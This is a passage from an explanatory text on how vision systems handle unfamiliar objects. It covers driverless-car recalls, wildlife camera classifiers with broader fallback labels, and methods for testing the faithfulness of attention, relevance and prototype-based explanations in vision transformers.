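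The car's log made the failure easy to follow afterwards, but the operator had no comparable information at the time. Her tablet displayed the route and the car's movement, and the software gave no warning when it began to suppress braking. The logged labels also don't show why the software classified the laser data as a bicycle at one moment and an unknown object the next.

### Driverless taxis and their recalls

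Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in the United States, recalled the software of 1,212 vehicles in May 2025 after collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), the company attributed the collisions to how the system detected the object or how it responded to the detection, and marked the cause "not reported". A vision system could plausibly miss or misread a chain across a driveway, but the report does not establish whether such an error caused the collisions.

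Failed recognition is therefore one of two possible explanations, and it is unclear from the filing which applied to which collision. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had cited seven collisions, and Waymo told it about nine more. Nobody was hurt. In its own summary, NHTSA said only that the software might cause vehicles to hit such barriers, so citing this recall as a case of failed recognition adds an inference.

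Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives clearer evidence. It covers 3,871 vehicles that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. Waymo's cars in Phoenix "did not recognize" signs closing a ramp on one day in April and five times on another, and drove past them into planned construction zones. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo again gave two possible explanations for the Bay Area events, saying the software failed to recognise the zone "and/or" gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

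The April events show a recognition failure, but not necessarily one caused by an unknown class of object. Road signs and cones are familiar objects, and the difficulty may have been their arrangement or what they meant for the road ahead. The remedy included better recognition of construction zones and also made cars slow down when they detect that they *may* be in one. Slowing down is useful even when recognition remains uncertain, and Uber's "other" label did not trigger this kind of caution.

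A system can also recognize a hazard and still respond wrongly. In April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car on a 40 mph road detected potentially impassable flood water and slowed down, but still drove into it. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as slowing but not stopping after such a detection. A better detector of unfamiliar scenes would not have fixed this defect, because the car had already detected the hazard.

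### Wildlife cameras at new sites

Wildlife researchers use *camera traps*, which take pictures when heat or movement triggers them. Each camera stays in one place, so the same rocks and bushes appear behind every animal, and a classifier can easily come to rely on this background.

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used 57,868 images from 20 sites in the American Southwest to compare a convolutional network's performance at familiar and unfamiliar sites. They trained the network on images from some of the sites, then tested it on new images from those sites and from nine others. The animal classes were the same 15 throughout, so this was covariate shift, as in the ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet benchmarks.

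| Images given to the classifier | Error at training sites | Error at new sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

Cropping away most of the background roughly halved the errors but did not close the gap between old and new sites. The mix of animals was similar in both groups of sites, so it probably doesn't explain the gap. The team did not address species that the classifier had never seen, leaving them for later work. Both problems occur together in new regions, where Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, reported that accuracy sometimes fell "catastrophically" because of new backgrounds and previously unseen species.

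Much larger models have reduced the problem but not removed it. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of BioCLIP 2 on archived pictures from 546 camera traps. The model matches images with the names of more than 800,000 species. Its accuracy was above 90% at 161 of the sites but between 50% and 80% at another 162. These are closed-set results, because the researchers gave the model a list of the species expected at each site.

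They also tested the learning step of open-world recognition. They updated the model with all the labelled pictures taken so far at a site, then measured its accuracy on the next period, usually about a month. For 20 sites reported in detail, ordinary retraining lowered average accuracy from 75.8% to 53.2%. Each period had few pictures of most species, and both the animals and the scenery changed between periods. A method that adjusted fewer parameters and gave more weight to rare species raised the average to 82.2%. Bendale and Boult's cycle of rejecting, labelling and learning can therefore make a system worse if engineers retrain it in the ordinary way.

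### Falling back to a broader group

SpeciesNet, Google's open-source wildlife classifier, routinely reports a broader category when it can't identify the species, such as "cat" when it can't distinguish a leopard from a cheetah. It pairs MegaDetector, which finds animals, people and vehicles without naming species, with a convolutional classifier that has a fixed list of 2,498 categories.

When *SpeciesNet* isn't confident about a species, it can fall back to a broader group, which Google's documentation calls "rollup". For example, if the classifier scores a picture 0.45 for leopard and 0.40 for cheetah, neither score is convincing, but they add up to 0.85 for the cat family, so the system can return "cat family". It can move up from species to genus, family, order, class or the whole animal kingdom, stopping where the score is high enough. If this produces no answer but MegaDetector has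 found an animal, the system returns "animal", and it uses "unknown" only as a last resort.

Users can also enter a country. If the system's rules exclude a predicted species from that country, the final label names only a broader group. According to the documentation, the system might otherwise report a kangaroo in England. The same rule could hide a correct identification of an animal that had escaped from a zoo.

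Google's *Where wild things roam* (Birch and Morris, 2026) reports that SpeciesNet finds 99.4% of images containing animals in test projects kept out of training. It names a species 83% of the time, and 94.5% of those names are correct. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (Fergus, 2026) tested SpeciesNet on 31,131 images from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi, where it named a species in only 57% of images and had a species accuracy of 53.0%. The figures are easier to compare per thousand animal images, assuming Fergus's accuracy counts an image without a species name as a failure.

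| Per 1,000 images | Google's test | African sites |
|---|---|---|
| Correct species | 784 | 530 |
| Wrong species | 46 | 40 |
| No species named | 170 | 430 |

On this reading, SpeciesNet was about as reliable at the African sites when it named a species, with roughly 93% of names correct. But it named one much less often, as a cautious system should when it is less certain, so people have to identify many more animals themselves.

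Fergus also tested DeepFaune-SSA, which pairs MegaDetector with a vision transformer trained on 33 groups of African animals. Its species accuracy was 90.1%, which suggests that a regional model can be much better at naming the animals it was built for, though the 90.1% is also a closed-set score.

Birch and Morris don't report how accurate the broader labels are. A single accuracy figure would mean little anyway, because "animal" is correct for every animal, while a narrower label such as "cat family" can be wrong. A useful test would report accuracy separately for each level of label, along with how often the system used that level.

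*Hierarchical Re-Classification* (Markoff and Galaktionovs, 2025) provides some indirect evidence. Markoff and Galaktionovs run Animal Detect, a commercial platform that uses SpeciesNet, and examined SpeciesNet's labels for 15,031 detections in African images. SpeciesNet had labelled 2,862 of these only "animal", 288 only "mammal" and 891 "blank" (no animal present). A rule that applied when several bird species were among SpeciesNet's top five guesses changed 761 labels from "animal" or "blank" to "bird", and 96.8% of these changes were correct.

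The fallback label "animal" was vague but true for a bird, whereas "blank" was wrong, and a researcher who deleted the blank images would have lost the bird. The paper doesn't report how many of the 761 came from each group. A further step compared images using CLIP vectors and reclassified another 456 detections, 440 of them correctly. That 96.5% accuracy applies only to the detections changed in this step, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of SpeciesNet's original broad labels.

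A broad label from the fallback also doesn't show that a species is new to the system, because two similar known species can produce the same label as an animal that isn't on the list. An unlisted animal that resembles a known species may still get a confident species name. SpeciesNet's output includes its top five guesses and the part of the system that produced the final label, which gives a reviewer some idea of why the label is broad, but someone still has to decide whether the animal is new to the system. Birch and Morris describe how Australian researchers did the rest of the open-world cycle by hand, training their own version on local animals missing from the original list, such as the musky rat-kangaroo.

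### What these records leave out

Many mistakes leave no record. Uber's records listed 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its test cars in autonomous mode, but such a list would not include a car that mislabelled a pedestrian and passed her safely. While developing his alerting software, Fergus found that an early version had opened a picture before the camera finished sending it, detected no animal and raised no alert. A ranger waiting for alerts could not have told this failure from an empty road.

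Research archives have similar gaps. Jeon and colleagues kept only pictures in which MegaDetector had found an animal with confidence above 0.8, and they separately scored species with fewer than ten pictures in a period. These choices are sensible for a stable comparison, but they leave missed animals and rare visitors out of the main results, and those cases are the most relevant to recognising unfamiliar animals.

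Accidents also tend to have several causes, and removing any one of them might have changed the outcome. In Tempe, Uber's software had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements and found that, assuming perfect sensors, its system would have avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The NTSB also concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid her or reduce the impact. The crash shows that unstable labels can contribute to a death, but it doesn't show how much of the risk in such cars comes from labelling.

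The people who publish these records often have a stake in them. Google reported SpeciesNet's high scores, and the developer of an alerting system that uses other models reported the lower ones. Waymo wrote its three recall filings itself and gave no cause in the field for it in any of them. Its 2025 filing mentions 16 collisions with gates and chains over about two years but not how many such barriers its cars stopped for, so readers can't calculate an error rate from it.

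## Attention and relevance maps, tested by altering the image

When a vision transformer labels a horse "dog", its attention weights record how strongly the class token drew on each of the other tokens. An engineer can colour each patch by its weight to make a map, which often highlights the animal. This is the simplest post-hoc explanation of a transformer, and its appeal is that it uses numbers the model actually computed.

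Attention weights can still mislead. A map must show either one of ViT-Base's 144 heads or an average of many heads that may have different functions. Each weight also applies to a token, not to the image patch where that token started. By the last layer, the token for a patch of grass has been mixed with other tokens eleven times and may mostly carry information about the horse's head.

The weights also leave out the value vectors, which determine what each token contributes. Suppose the class token attends to the grass with a weight of 0.8 and to the dog's head with a weight of 0.2. If, at a weight of 1, the grass token's value vector would add 0.1 to the "dog" logit and the head token's would add 3, their actual contributions are 0.08 and 0.6. The map shows the grass as four times brighter, although the head contributed more than seven times as much.

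In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) measured how well attention reflects each word's influence on a small text transformer that predicted whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out the words one at a time, ranked them by how much the probability of the right answer changed, and compared this ranking with the class token's attention. The average rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer but only 0.29 in the sixth and last, the layer people usually look at.

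### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema's remedy, *attention rollout*, traces attention back to the input through all the layers:

$$A_l=0.5\,W_l+0.5\,I,\qquad \text{rollout}=A_L\,A_{L-1}\cdots A_1$$

$W_l$ is the matrix of attention weights in layer $l$, averaged over its heads. The identity matrix $I$ represents the part of each token that bypasses attention. Multiplying the matrices across layers sums each input patch's contributions to the class token over every path between them.

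Take three tokens, in the order class, head, grass, and two layers. In the first layer, the grass token gives 80% of its attention to the head and 20% to itself. In the second, the class token gives 80% to the grass and 20% to the head. Otherwise, each token attends only to itself. After averaging with the identity matrix, the product is

$$A_2A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.1&0.4\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0.4&0.6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.26&0.24\\0&1&0\\0&0.4&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

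The top row is for the class token. In the last layer, its raw attention weight on the grass is four times its weight on the head, but rollout assigns 0.26 to the head and 0.24 to the grass, because much of the information the grass token passed on came from the head.

In the verb experiment, rollout raised the last-layer correlation from 0.29 to 0.71. On a larger model that classified the sentiment of sentences, the correlation with a gradient-based measure of importance rose only from 0.09 to 0.13. Rollout leaves out the value vectors and the small network in each layer that processes each token separately. It also doesn't depend on the class, so the maps for "dog" and "cat" are identical for the same image.

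### Relevance for a chosen class

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, designed a method that traces relevance backwards from one class. To explain "dog", it gives the "dog" output a relevance of 1 and every other output 0. Each unit then passes its relevance to the units that fed it, in proportion to their positive contributions. If three inputs contribute 3, 1 and −2 to a unit with a relevance of 1, they receive 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

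When a layer combines two computed quantities, as attention does when it multiplies weights by values, this rule can change the total relevance or produce very large individual shares that cancel out. The method therefore rescales the shares to keep each layer's total at 1.

Every attention weight now has a relevance. It also has a gradient, which measures how much the score for "dog" would rise if that weight increased slightly. The method combines them into one matrix per layer:

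$$\bar A_l=I+\mathbb{E}_h\left(\nabla A_l\odot R_l\right)^{+}$$

Here $\nabla A_l$ holds the gradients, $R_l$ holds the relevances and $\odot$ multiplies them entry by entry. The plus sign keeps only positive values, and $\mathbb{E}_h$ averages over the heads. The method multiplies the layers' resulting matrices together, as rollout does, and takes the class token's row. For ViT-Base, the 196 patch entries in that row form a 14 × 14 grid, which the method enlarges to the size of the image.

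The starting relevance and the gradients both depend on the chosen class, so the map can change when someone asks about "cat" instead. In pictures of two animals, Chefer and her co-authors obtained a separate map for each. (Some other transformers build class-specific attention into the model itself.)

### Removing patches in order of importance

In a *deletion test*, researchers mask the parts of an image that a map ranks highest, a few at a time, and record how quickly the model's accuracy or confidence falls. An *insertion test* starts from a blank image and adds the highest-ranked parts first. The score for each test is the area under the resulting curve, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

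Chefer and colleagues masked 10% to 90% of the pixels in ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, starting with the most relevant, and measured ViT-Base's accuracy. They also tried masking the least relevant pixels first, in which case a good map should keep accuracy high. Grad-CAM, in the table below, is a gradient method borrowed from convolutional networks.

| Map | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) |
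|---|---|---|
| Chefer's relevance | 17.03 | 54.16 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.1 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 23.99 | 45.55 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 41.52 |

The paper describes its method's lead as a large margin. That is fair for raw attention but generous for rollout, which is only about one point behind in the right-hand column. Most ImageNet photographs have one labelled subject, so a map that ignores the class can do well just by finding that subject.

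Pictures that contain two classes are a harder test. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) set the 196 patches of each image to zero one by one, once starting with the most important and once with the least important. It scored each method by subtracting the area under the first curve from the area under the second, so a higher score is better. On ImageNet, rollout scored 0.27, a relevance-propagation method 0.34 and the paper's own method, BiCAM, 0.38. On two-class images from the VOC collection, rollout fell to 0.15, while relevance propagation rose to 0.40 and BiCAM to 0.46. BiCAM's narrow lead needs independent confirmation because the paper was testing its own method, but rollout's drop would be expected from its formula.

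*Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) compared a vision transformer's relevance maps with random maps, a useful control, on 2,000 images. The area under the insertion curve was 0.20 higher for the relevance maps (the maximum is 1), so they contain information about what the model uses.

Some comparisons also give maps higher scores for highlighting the labelled object. *DAVE* (2026), for instance, measures how much of each map lies inside a box drawn around the object. This tests how well the map locates the object more than how faithfully it shows what the classifier used. If a classifier recognises cows by the grass around them, a faithful map will highlight the grass and score badly.

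### Bright patches of empty background

In many large vision transformers, attention maps have isolated bright spots on blank sky or plain walls. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues traced these spots to tokens whose vectors were roughly ten times longer than the rest. Such tokens made up 2.37% of the total in the largest DINOv2 model. They appeared around the middle layers, mostly in patches that closely resembled their neighbours.

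To test what the long tokens contained, the team trained linear models on single tokens. These correctly predicted a token's position in the image 41.7% of the time for ordinary tokens and 22.8% for long ones. They correctly named the aircraft model in a photograph 17.1% of the time from an ordinary token and 79.1% from a long one. The transformer had apparently discarded information about dull patches and used their tokens to store information about the whole picture, so a bright spot on empty sky may reflect evidence about the plane.

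To fix this, they added a few *register tokens*, which start out the same for every image, as the class token does, and give the model somewhere else to keep this information. With four registers, the long patch tokens disappeared and a DINOv2 model's ImageNet accuracy rose from 84.3% to 84.8%. A program that uses the model's features to locate objects without labels improved from 35.3% to 55.4% on one collection, but it did slightly worse with a CLIP-type model.

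In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) reproduced the main findings but qualified two of them. Long tokens also occur in some smaller models, contrary to the original claim. Some bright spots in attention maps also belong to tokens of ordinary length.

Adding registers this way requires retraining the model, but *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that works on a finished model. In a CLIP-type ViT-B/16, fewer than ten neurons in the sixth layer seemed to cause the long vectors. The researchers added an extra token, copied each such neuron's highest activation into it, and set the neuron to zero at every other position. This moved the long vectors to the extra token. On a DINOv2 model, the method improved object location from 32.2% to 53.8%, close to the 56.2% of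 a model trained with registers, and left ImageNet accuracy unchanged. Simply switching the neurons off in the CLIP-type model cut its accuracy by about 20%, so the model evidently relies on whatever they store.

Cleaner maps are not necessarily more faithful. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, blocked the class token from attending to either the registers or the patches in the last layer of DINOv2 models. In the two smaller models, the patches alone gave almost the same output as the full model. In the two larger ones, the outputs diverged, and a classifier relying on the patches alone did poorly. For one image in the largest model, the patch contribution and the full output had a cosine similarity of −0.009, so they were essentially unrelated. The map of that image looks tidy, but it shows how the model divided a small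 share of its attention among patches that hardly affected the output.

This criticism applies to maps of the last layer. Rollout and Chefer's method could in principle follow information into the registers and out again. The criticism also doesn't apply to every model, since the ViT-Base-sized DINOv2 model was one of the two that behaved as people assume. But it does mean that people can't judge a map by how clean it looks.

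### Scrambling the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test that alters the network instead of the image. The test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output backwards, and recomputes the map after each layer. If the map explains what the network learned, it should change a great deal once the learned weights are gone.

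Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the researchers scrambled parts of the network. Maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method that passes only positive gradients backwards, stayed the same however much of the network was scrambled. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without any learning. With another method, integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several layers had become random. The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise, and guided backpropagation still produced plausible-looking highlights.

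Adebayo and his co-authors concluded that methods that fail the test are unsuitable for tasks such as debugging a model or finding outliers in data. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes passing as a necessary condition. It is not sufficient, because a program that coloured patches at random, using the network's weights as the seed, would pass easily.

Those experiments used networks without attention, mostly convolutional ones. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to HiT, a transformer variant designed for patch-by-patch explanation, and found that HiT's maps changed strongly. Rollout uses only attention weights, so scrambling the final layer, which computes the class scores, cannot change its map. Chefer's method starts from those scores, so its maps can change.

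### An image with holes is unfamiliar too

A serious objection to deletion tests is that they measure faithfulness on out-of-distribution images, where classifiers often behave erratically. A photograph with grey squares over the horse's legs is unlike anything in the training data. If the "dog" score falls, the model may have been using the legs, or it may be reacting to the squares.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker, Erhan and colleagues replaced a randomly chosen 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with an average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The damaged pictures still contained most of the information needed to name the object, and the original network had failed largely because it had never seen such pictures.

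*Sparse but Not Simpler* compares a map's removal order with a random one, which controls for the amount removed. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because random holes are scattered while a map's holes tend to clump together, and the two patterns may affect a network differently.

Hooker and her co-authors proposed a remedy called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It masks the pixels that a method ranks highest, in both the training and the test images, and trains a new network on the masked training images. If accuracy falls sharply, the missing pixels must have carried information that the rest of the image could not replace. The researchers trained five networks for every setting. Plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than random rankings, but two methods that combine many noisy copies of a map did much better.

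To check the test itself, they generated artificial data for which they knew the right answer. Each example was a list of 16 numbers, only four of which carried information about the label. They then removed the numbers in the worst possible order, useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy dropped quickly, so the ordinary deletion test would have produced a good score for a ranking that was exactly backwards. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the numbers were gone and the four useful ones began to be removed.

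Maps can also be tested on images where the cause of the model's error is known. Jiang and colleagues used about a thousand pictures of objects with text written on top, chosen to make CLIP name the wrong thing. CLIP did so on 50.5% of the pictures, but on only 7.6% after they filled the text area with its average colour. The text therefore caused most of the errors, and a map of those pictures that highlighted only the object would be wrong. This test doesn't require ranking every patch, though covering the text still alters the image.

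Retraining has its own weaknesses. It produces a different network from the one whose decision needed explaining, and the new network may learn to use clues that the original ignored. If the same information appears in several parts of the image, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found a subtler fault. The holes left by the removed pixels can reveal the answer. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map marks the object, so the test removes pixels from that side. The retrained network can then infer the answer from the position of the hole and keep its accuracy, which gives the good map a bad score. Their alternative, ROAD, fills the holes so that their outlines are hard to detect and skips the retraining,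 which reduces computation by up to 99%. According to *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), however, both ROAR and ROAD favour blurry maps.

*Back to the Baseline* (2025) ran deletion and insertion tests on a pretrained vision transformer, using nine fillings and 6,000 explanations. The deletion ranking of methods varied so much with the filling that the paper calls it unreliable, and the insertion ranking was slightly unstable. Small leads in such tests, including BiCAM's and some of Chefer's, are therefore weak evidence. Rollout's failure on two-class images is more convincing because the gap is large and rollout's formula explains it.

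### What a map shows about an unknown object

If the cat-dog-car classifier labels a horse "dog", a perfectly faithful map shows which parts of the picture counted towards "dog", but not whether "dog" was a good label or whether the list of labels should have included "horse".

In the earlier softmax example, the "dog" logit was 5 for a dog and 1 for a horse. Chefer's method starts both explanations with a relevance of 1, so it loses this difference at the first step. Software often also stretches each map to the full range of colours, which removes differences in overall strength. The two maps could therefore look equally bright, so the logit is a better guide to how strong the evidence was.

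A map of positive evidence also can't mark missing features, which Dietterich and Guyer consider the main sign of an unfamiliar object. If fur alone produced the horse's dog logit, the map will highlight the fur but won't show that a dog's muzzle and paws are missing. A person could notice this only by knowing what the maps of real dogs usually highlight.

A faithful map does not imply a correct answer either. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) tested maps for models that answer questions about images, and scored right and wrong answers separately. On one benchmark, the insertion score of its own method was 0.603 for right answers and 0.591 for wrong ones, while rollout scored 0.541 and 0.531. This suggests that a map can show the source of a mistake about as well as the source of a correct answer, although wrong answers are not the same as unknown objects.

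Maps are likely to help most when the evidence for a label lies outside the object being identified. In the photograph of a flying fox with oranges behind it, a faithful map for "orange" would highlight the fruit, so a person would see that the label did not refer to the bat and that the animal was still unidentified. A map that highlights only grass gives a good reason to doubt the label "dog", though user studies are needed to show whether people act on such clues.

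The map gives no such clue for near unknowns. If the classifier calls a wolf a dog, a faithful map will probably highlight the muzzle and ears, as it would for a real dog. A viewer would have to recognise the wolf without the map's help, and might trust the label more because the highlighted parts look right.

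## Transformers that explain by parts, tested on fine-grained classes

When a model labels a wolf "dog", a relevance map can highlight the wolf's muzzle, but it doesn't show why that muzzle should count as a dog's. A prototype network provides a kind of reason by comparing parts of the new image with *prototypes*, example parts it learned in training. A person can look at each matched pair. This explanation is built in because the network computes its decision from the same comparisons.

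The idea became popular with ProtoPNet, a convolutional network that Chen, Li and colleagues presented in *This Looks Like That* in 2019. ProtoPNet turns an image into a grid of vectors and gives each class a fixed number of prototypes, which are vectors of the same length. It finds the grid position most similar to each prototype, then scores each class by a weighted sum of these similarities. Training moves each prototype towards patches from its own class and away from patches of other classes. A further step, *projection*, replaces each prototype with the nearest vector from a training photograph. To explain why a bird was classified as a cardinal, the network can then show the bird's crest next to the crest of a particular cardinal in the training set.

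Researchers mostly test such models on *fine-grained* classes, which differ only in details. The usual datasets are CUB, with 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and Stanford Cars, with 16,185 photographs of 196 car models.

### Why the idea was hard to move

A prototype's match at one position is informative only if the token there describes that position. Because a vision transformer mixes information across tokens, the final token for a patch of sky may carry information about a bird elsewhere in the image. If a prototype matches that token, the explanation will show a box around the sky, even if the bird caused the match.

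Xue, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *ProtoPFormer*, attached ProtoPNet's prototypes to the patch tokens of three small pretrained transformers. High similarity scores were scattered across the image and often fell on the background, a problem they call "prototype distraction". For a red-winged blackbird, two of the prototypes matched the background. Two related methods learned prototypes that matched grass when identifying dog breeds, probably because dogs often stand on it.

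ProtoPNet itself lost almost no accuracy on birds in Xue and colleagues' results, although they also describe a notable loss of accuracy. On the transformer DeiT-Small, it classified 84.0% of bird photographs correctly, against 84.3% for the same transformer without prototypes. On the smaller DeiT-Tiny, it did slightly better than the plain transformer. ProtoPNet's accuracy therefore gives little indication that its explanations have gone wrong. Some of its successors lost more accuracy. ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree, fell almost 14 points below plain DeiT-Small.

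A prototype that matches grass may be a faithful explanation that exposes a flaw in the network, if the network really does use grass to recognise a wolfhound. But the box over the grass is misleading if the token there carries information about the dog, and the picture would look the same either way.

ProtoPFormer tackles distraction with two sets of prototypes. It compares global prototypes only with the class token, and local prototypes only with the patch tokens that probably belong to the object. To choose those tokens, it ranks the 196 patches by attention rollout and, for birds, keeps the top 81. Rollout ignores the class, but this matters little here because the aim is only to separate object from background.

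A training penalty focuses each local prototype on a small area and keeps prototypes of the same class apart. It fits a two-dimensional bell curve to each prototype's map of similarity scores, and penalises wide curves and curves of the same class whose centres are close together. The final score combines the scores from the global and local prototypes. In one example, the global prototypes slightly favoured "boat-tailed grackle" for an indigo bunting, but the local ones matched the bird's blue head and belly, giving the bunting a total of 32.2 points and the grackle 24.4.

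The highlighted regions look much more sensible. But the mask takes effect only in the last layer, after the tokens have exchanged information in all the earlier ones. It stops prototypes from matching background tokens, but it doesn't remove any background information the bird's tokens have picked up.

ProtoPFormer also leaves out projection. Xue and colleagues found that projection lowered accuracy on transformers, and they argue that a prototype should represent a feature across the whole training set. Ma, Donnelly and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers*, object that an unprojected prototype is an arbitrary vector. Software can display the nearest training patch, but that patch can be any distance from the prototype, so it may not resemble what the network uses. This objection seems right, and it is the main reason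 to prefer the explanations from their own model, ProtoViT.

### ProtoViT, step by step

ProtoViT starts with a pretrained transformer that produces 196 patch tokens and a class token. It subtracts the class token from each patch token, which is meant to leave what is distinctive about that position.

Each class has ten prototypes, each with up to four sub-parts. A sub-part is a vector that the network can match to one patch. Four patches cover the same share of the image as one position in ProtoPNet's coarser grid, but they don't have to form a square, so a prototype can follow the shape of a tail or a bent leg.

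The network matches sub-parts to patches *greedily*. It computes the cosine similarity of every sub-part with every patch, accepts the most similar pair, removes both from consideration and repeats. An adjacency rule limits each new choice to patches within one position of the last one chosen, including diagonally. Suppose a cardinal's crest prototype has two sub-parts, and the image has three patches:

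| Sub-part | Patch A | Patch B (next to A) | Patch C (far from A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tip of crest | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Base of crest | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The best pair is the tip and patch A, at 0.90. A is then unavailable and C is too far away, so the base pairs with B, at 0.70. The prototype's score is 1.60 out of a possible 2.

Some features don't need four sub-parts. Each sub-part therefore has a learned switch, and a *coherence* penalty makes it costly to keep sub-parts of the same prototype that differ greatly from one another. After training, the system rounds each switch to on or off. With $K$ sub-parts at the start and $m_j$ left in prototype $j$, the score is

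$$g_j=\frac{K}{m_j}\sum_{k\ \text{kept}}\cos\!\left(z_{(k)},p_j^{k}\right)$$

where $p_j^k$ is a sub-part and $z_{(k)}$ is the patch vector matched to it. The factor in front gives a pruned prototype the same maximum as a full one. If the system had pruned the base of the crest, the score would be 2 × 0.90 = 1.80.

The next step, projection, replaces each prototype with the most similar group of patches in the training photographs, so every sub-part corresponds to an exact square of a real picture. If training has already drawn real patches close to the prototypes, projection moves the prototypes very little and should change few decisions.

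The last layer turns prototype scores into a logit for each class:

$$\text{logit}_c=\sum_j w_{c,j}\,g_j$$

The weights between a prototype and classes other than its own start at −0.5, and the final stage of training pushes them towards zero so that the model scores each class mainly on evidence for it. For example, in a model that classifies only cardinals and scarlet tanagers, each prototype could have a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the other.

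| Prototype | Class | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Crest | Cardinal | 1.6 |
| Black face | Cardinal | 1.5 |
| Red body | Scarlet tanager | 1.4 |
| Black wing | Scarlet tanager | 0.5 |

The logits are 3.1 for "cardinal" and 1.9 for "scarlet tanager", which the softmax converts to 77% and 23%. A person can check every step from the prototype scores onwards, but the transformer that produced the vectors remains opaque.

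Such explanations can be useful when the model's prediction differs from the label. ProtoViT classified one test photograph labelled "summer tanager" as a scarlet tanager. The bird has black wings, which summer tanagers lack, so Ma and colleagues concluded that the label was probably wrong. They found two suspect photographs of woodpeckers the same way, while picking examples for the paper.

### One query for each class

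A second family of models, which includes INTR, has no prototypes. *A Simple Interpretable Transformer for Fine-Grained Image Classification and Analysis* (Paul, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) introduces INTR. An ordinary classifier uses its list of classes only in the last layer, which has separate weights for each class. INTR brings in the classes earlier by learning a query vector for each one. Each query uses attention to gather information from the image into a separate summary for its class, and the model scores all the summaries with a single shared vector $w$.

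In simplified form, with one attention step, the logit for class $c$ is

$$\text{logit}_c=\sum_n s_n\,\alpha_n^{(c)}$$

Here $s_n$ measures how strongly the contents of patch $n$ align with $w$, and is the same for every class. The attention weight $\alpha_n^{(c)}$ differs between classes. Suppose a photograph of a red-winged blackbird has three patches, with $s_n$ values of 5 for the red spot on the wing, 1 for the black body and 0 for the sky. If the query for "red-winged blackbird" gives them weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 0, the logit for that class is 4.2. If the query for "bronzed cowbird" gives them weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, its class's logit is 1.3. The blackbird's logit is higher only because its query gives more weight to the red spot, and the attention map shows this.

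*PROMPT-CAM* (Chowdhury, Paul and colleagues, 2025) points out that an ordinary classifier's patch vectors could all be identical copies of a description of the whole image. Because attention weights sum to 1, any weighted average of these vectors would be the same, and the attention map could highlight anything without affecting the answer. If all classes share one scoring vector, however, identical patches would give every class the same logit, so the model needs patches that differ and queries that attend to them differently to tell classes apart.

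The argument is neat, but it covers only a single attention step and leaves out the paths by which information bypasses attention. It also proves only that attention must differ between classes, not that it falls on features a biologist would name.

INTR and Prompt-CAM differ mainly in what they train. INTR builds on DETR, an object detector that combines a ResNet-50 with a transformer, and trains the whole network along with the queries and the shared vector. Prompt-CAM freezes a pretrained vision transformer and trains only the shared vector and some extra input tokens, called *prompts*. In the main version, the last layer receives one prompt per class, which serves the same purpose as INTR's query. The earlier layers receive prompts that are not tied to any class and only adapt the transformer to the task. With ViT-Base and 200 bird species, Prompt-CAM trains about 1.8 million parameters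 and keeps 86 million frozen.

Each attention head produces its own map, so the query for one species can produce a dozen maps. One head may highlight the tail and another the breast, because a class is easier to separate from all the others when several distinguishing features identify it. In INTR's maps of painted buntings, each of the eight heads highlighted much the same feature across photographs.

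To find which features matter, Prompt-CAM replaces the attention of one head at a time with equal weights on all patches. At each step, it chooses the head whose replacement lowers the score least, and it stops when the model misclassifies the image. For a distinctive bird, only a few heads may still have their original attention by then.

Both teams also edited photographs. After they erased the red spot from a red-winged blackbird, neither model recognised the species, and Prompt-CAM classified it as a bronzed cowbird. Recolouring the belly of a Baltimore oriole led INTR to classify it as an orchard oriole. These edits are more informative than grey squares because they change one nameable property and leave a fairly natural picture, but they are single examples.

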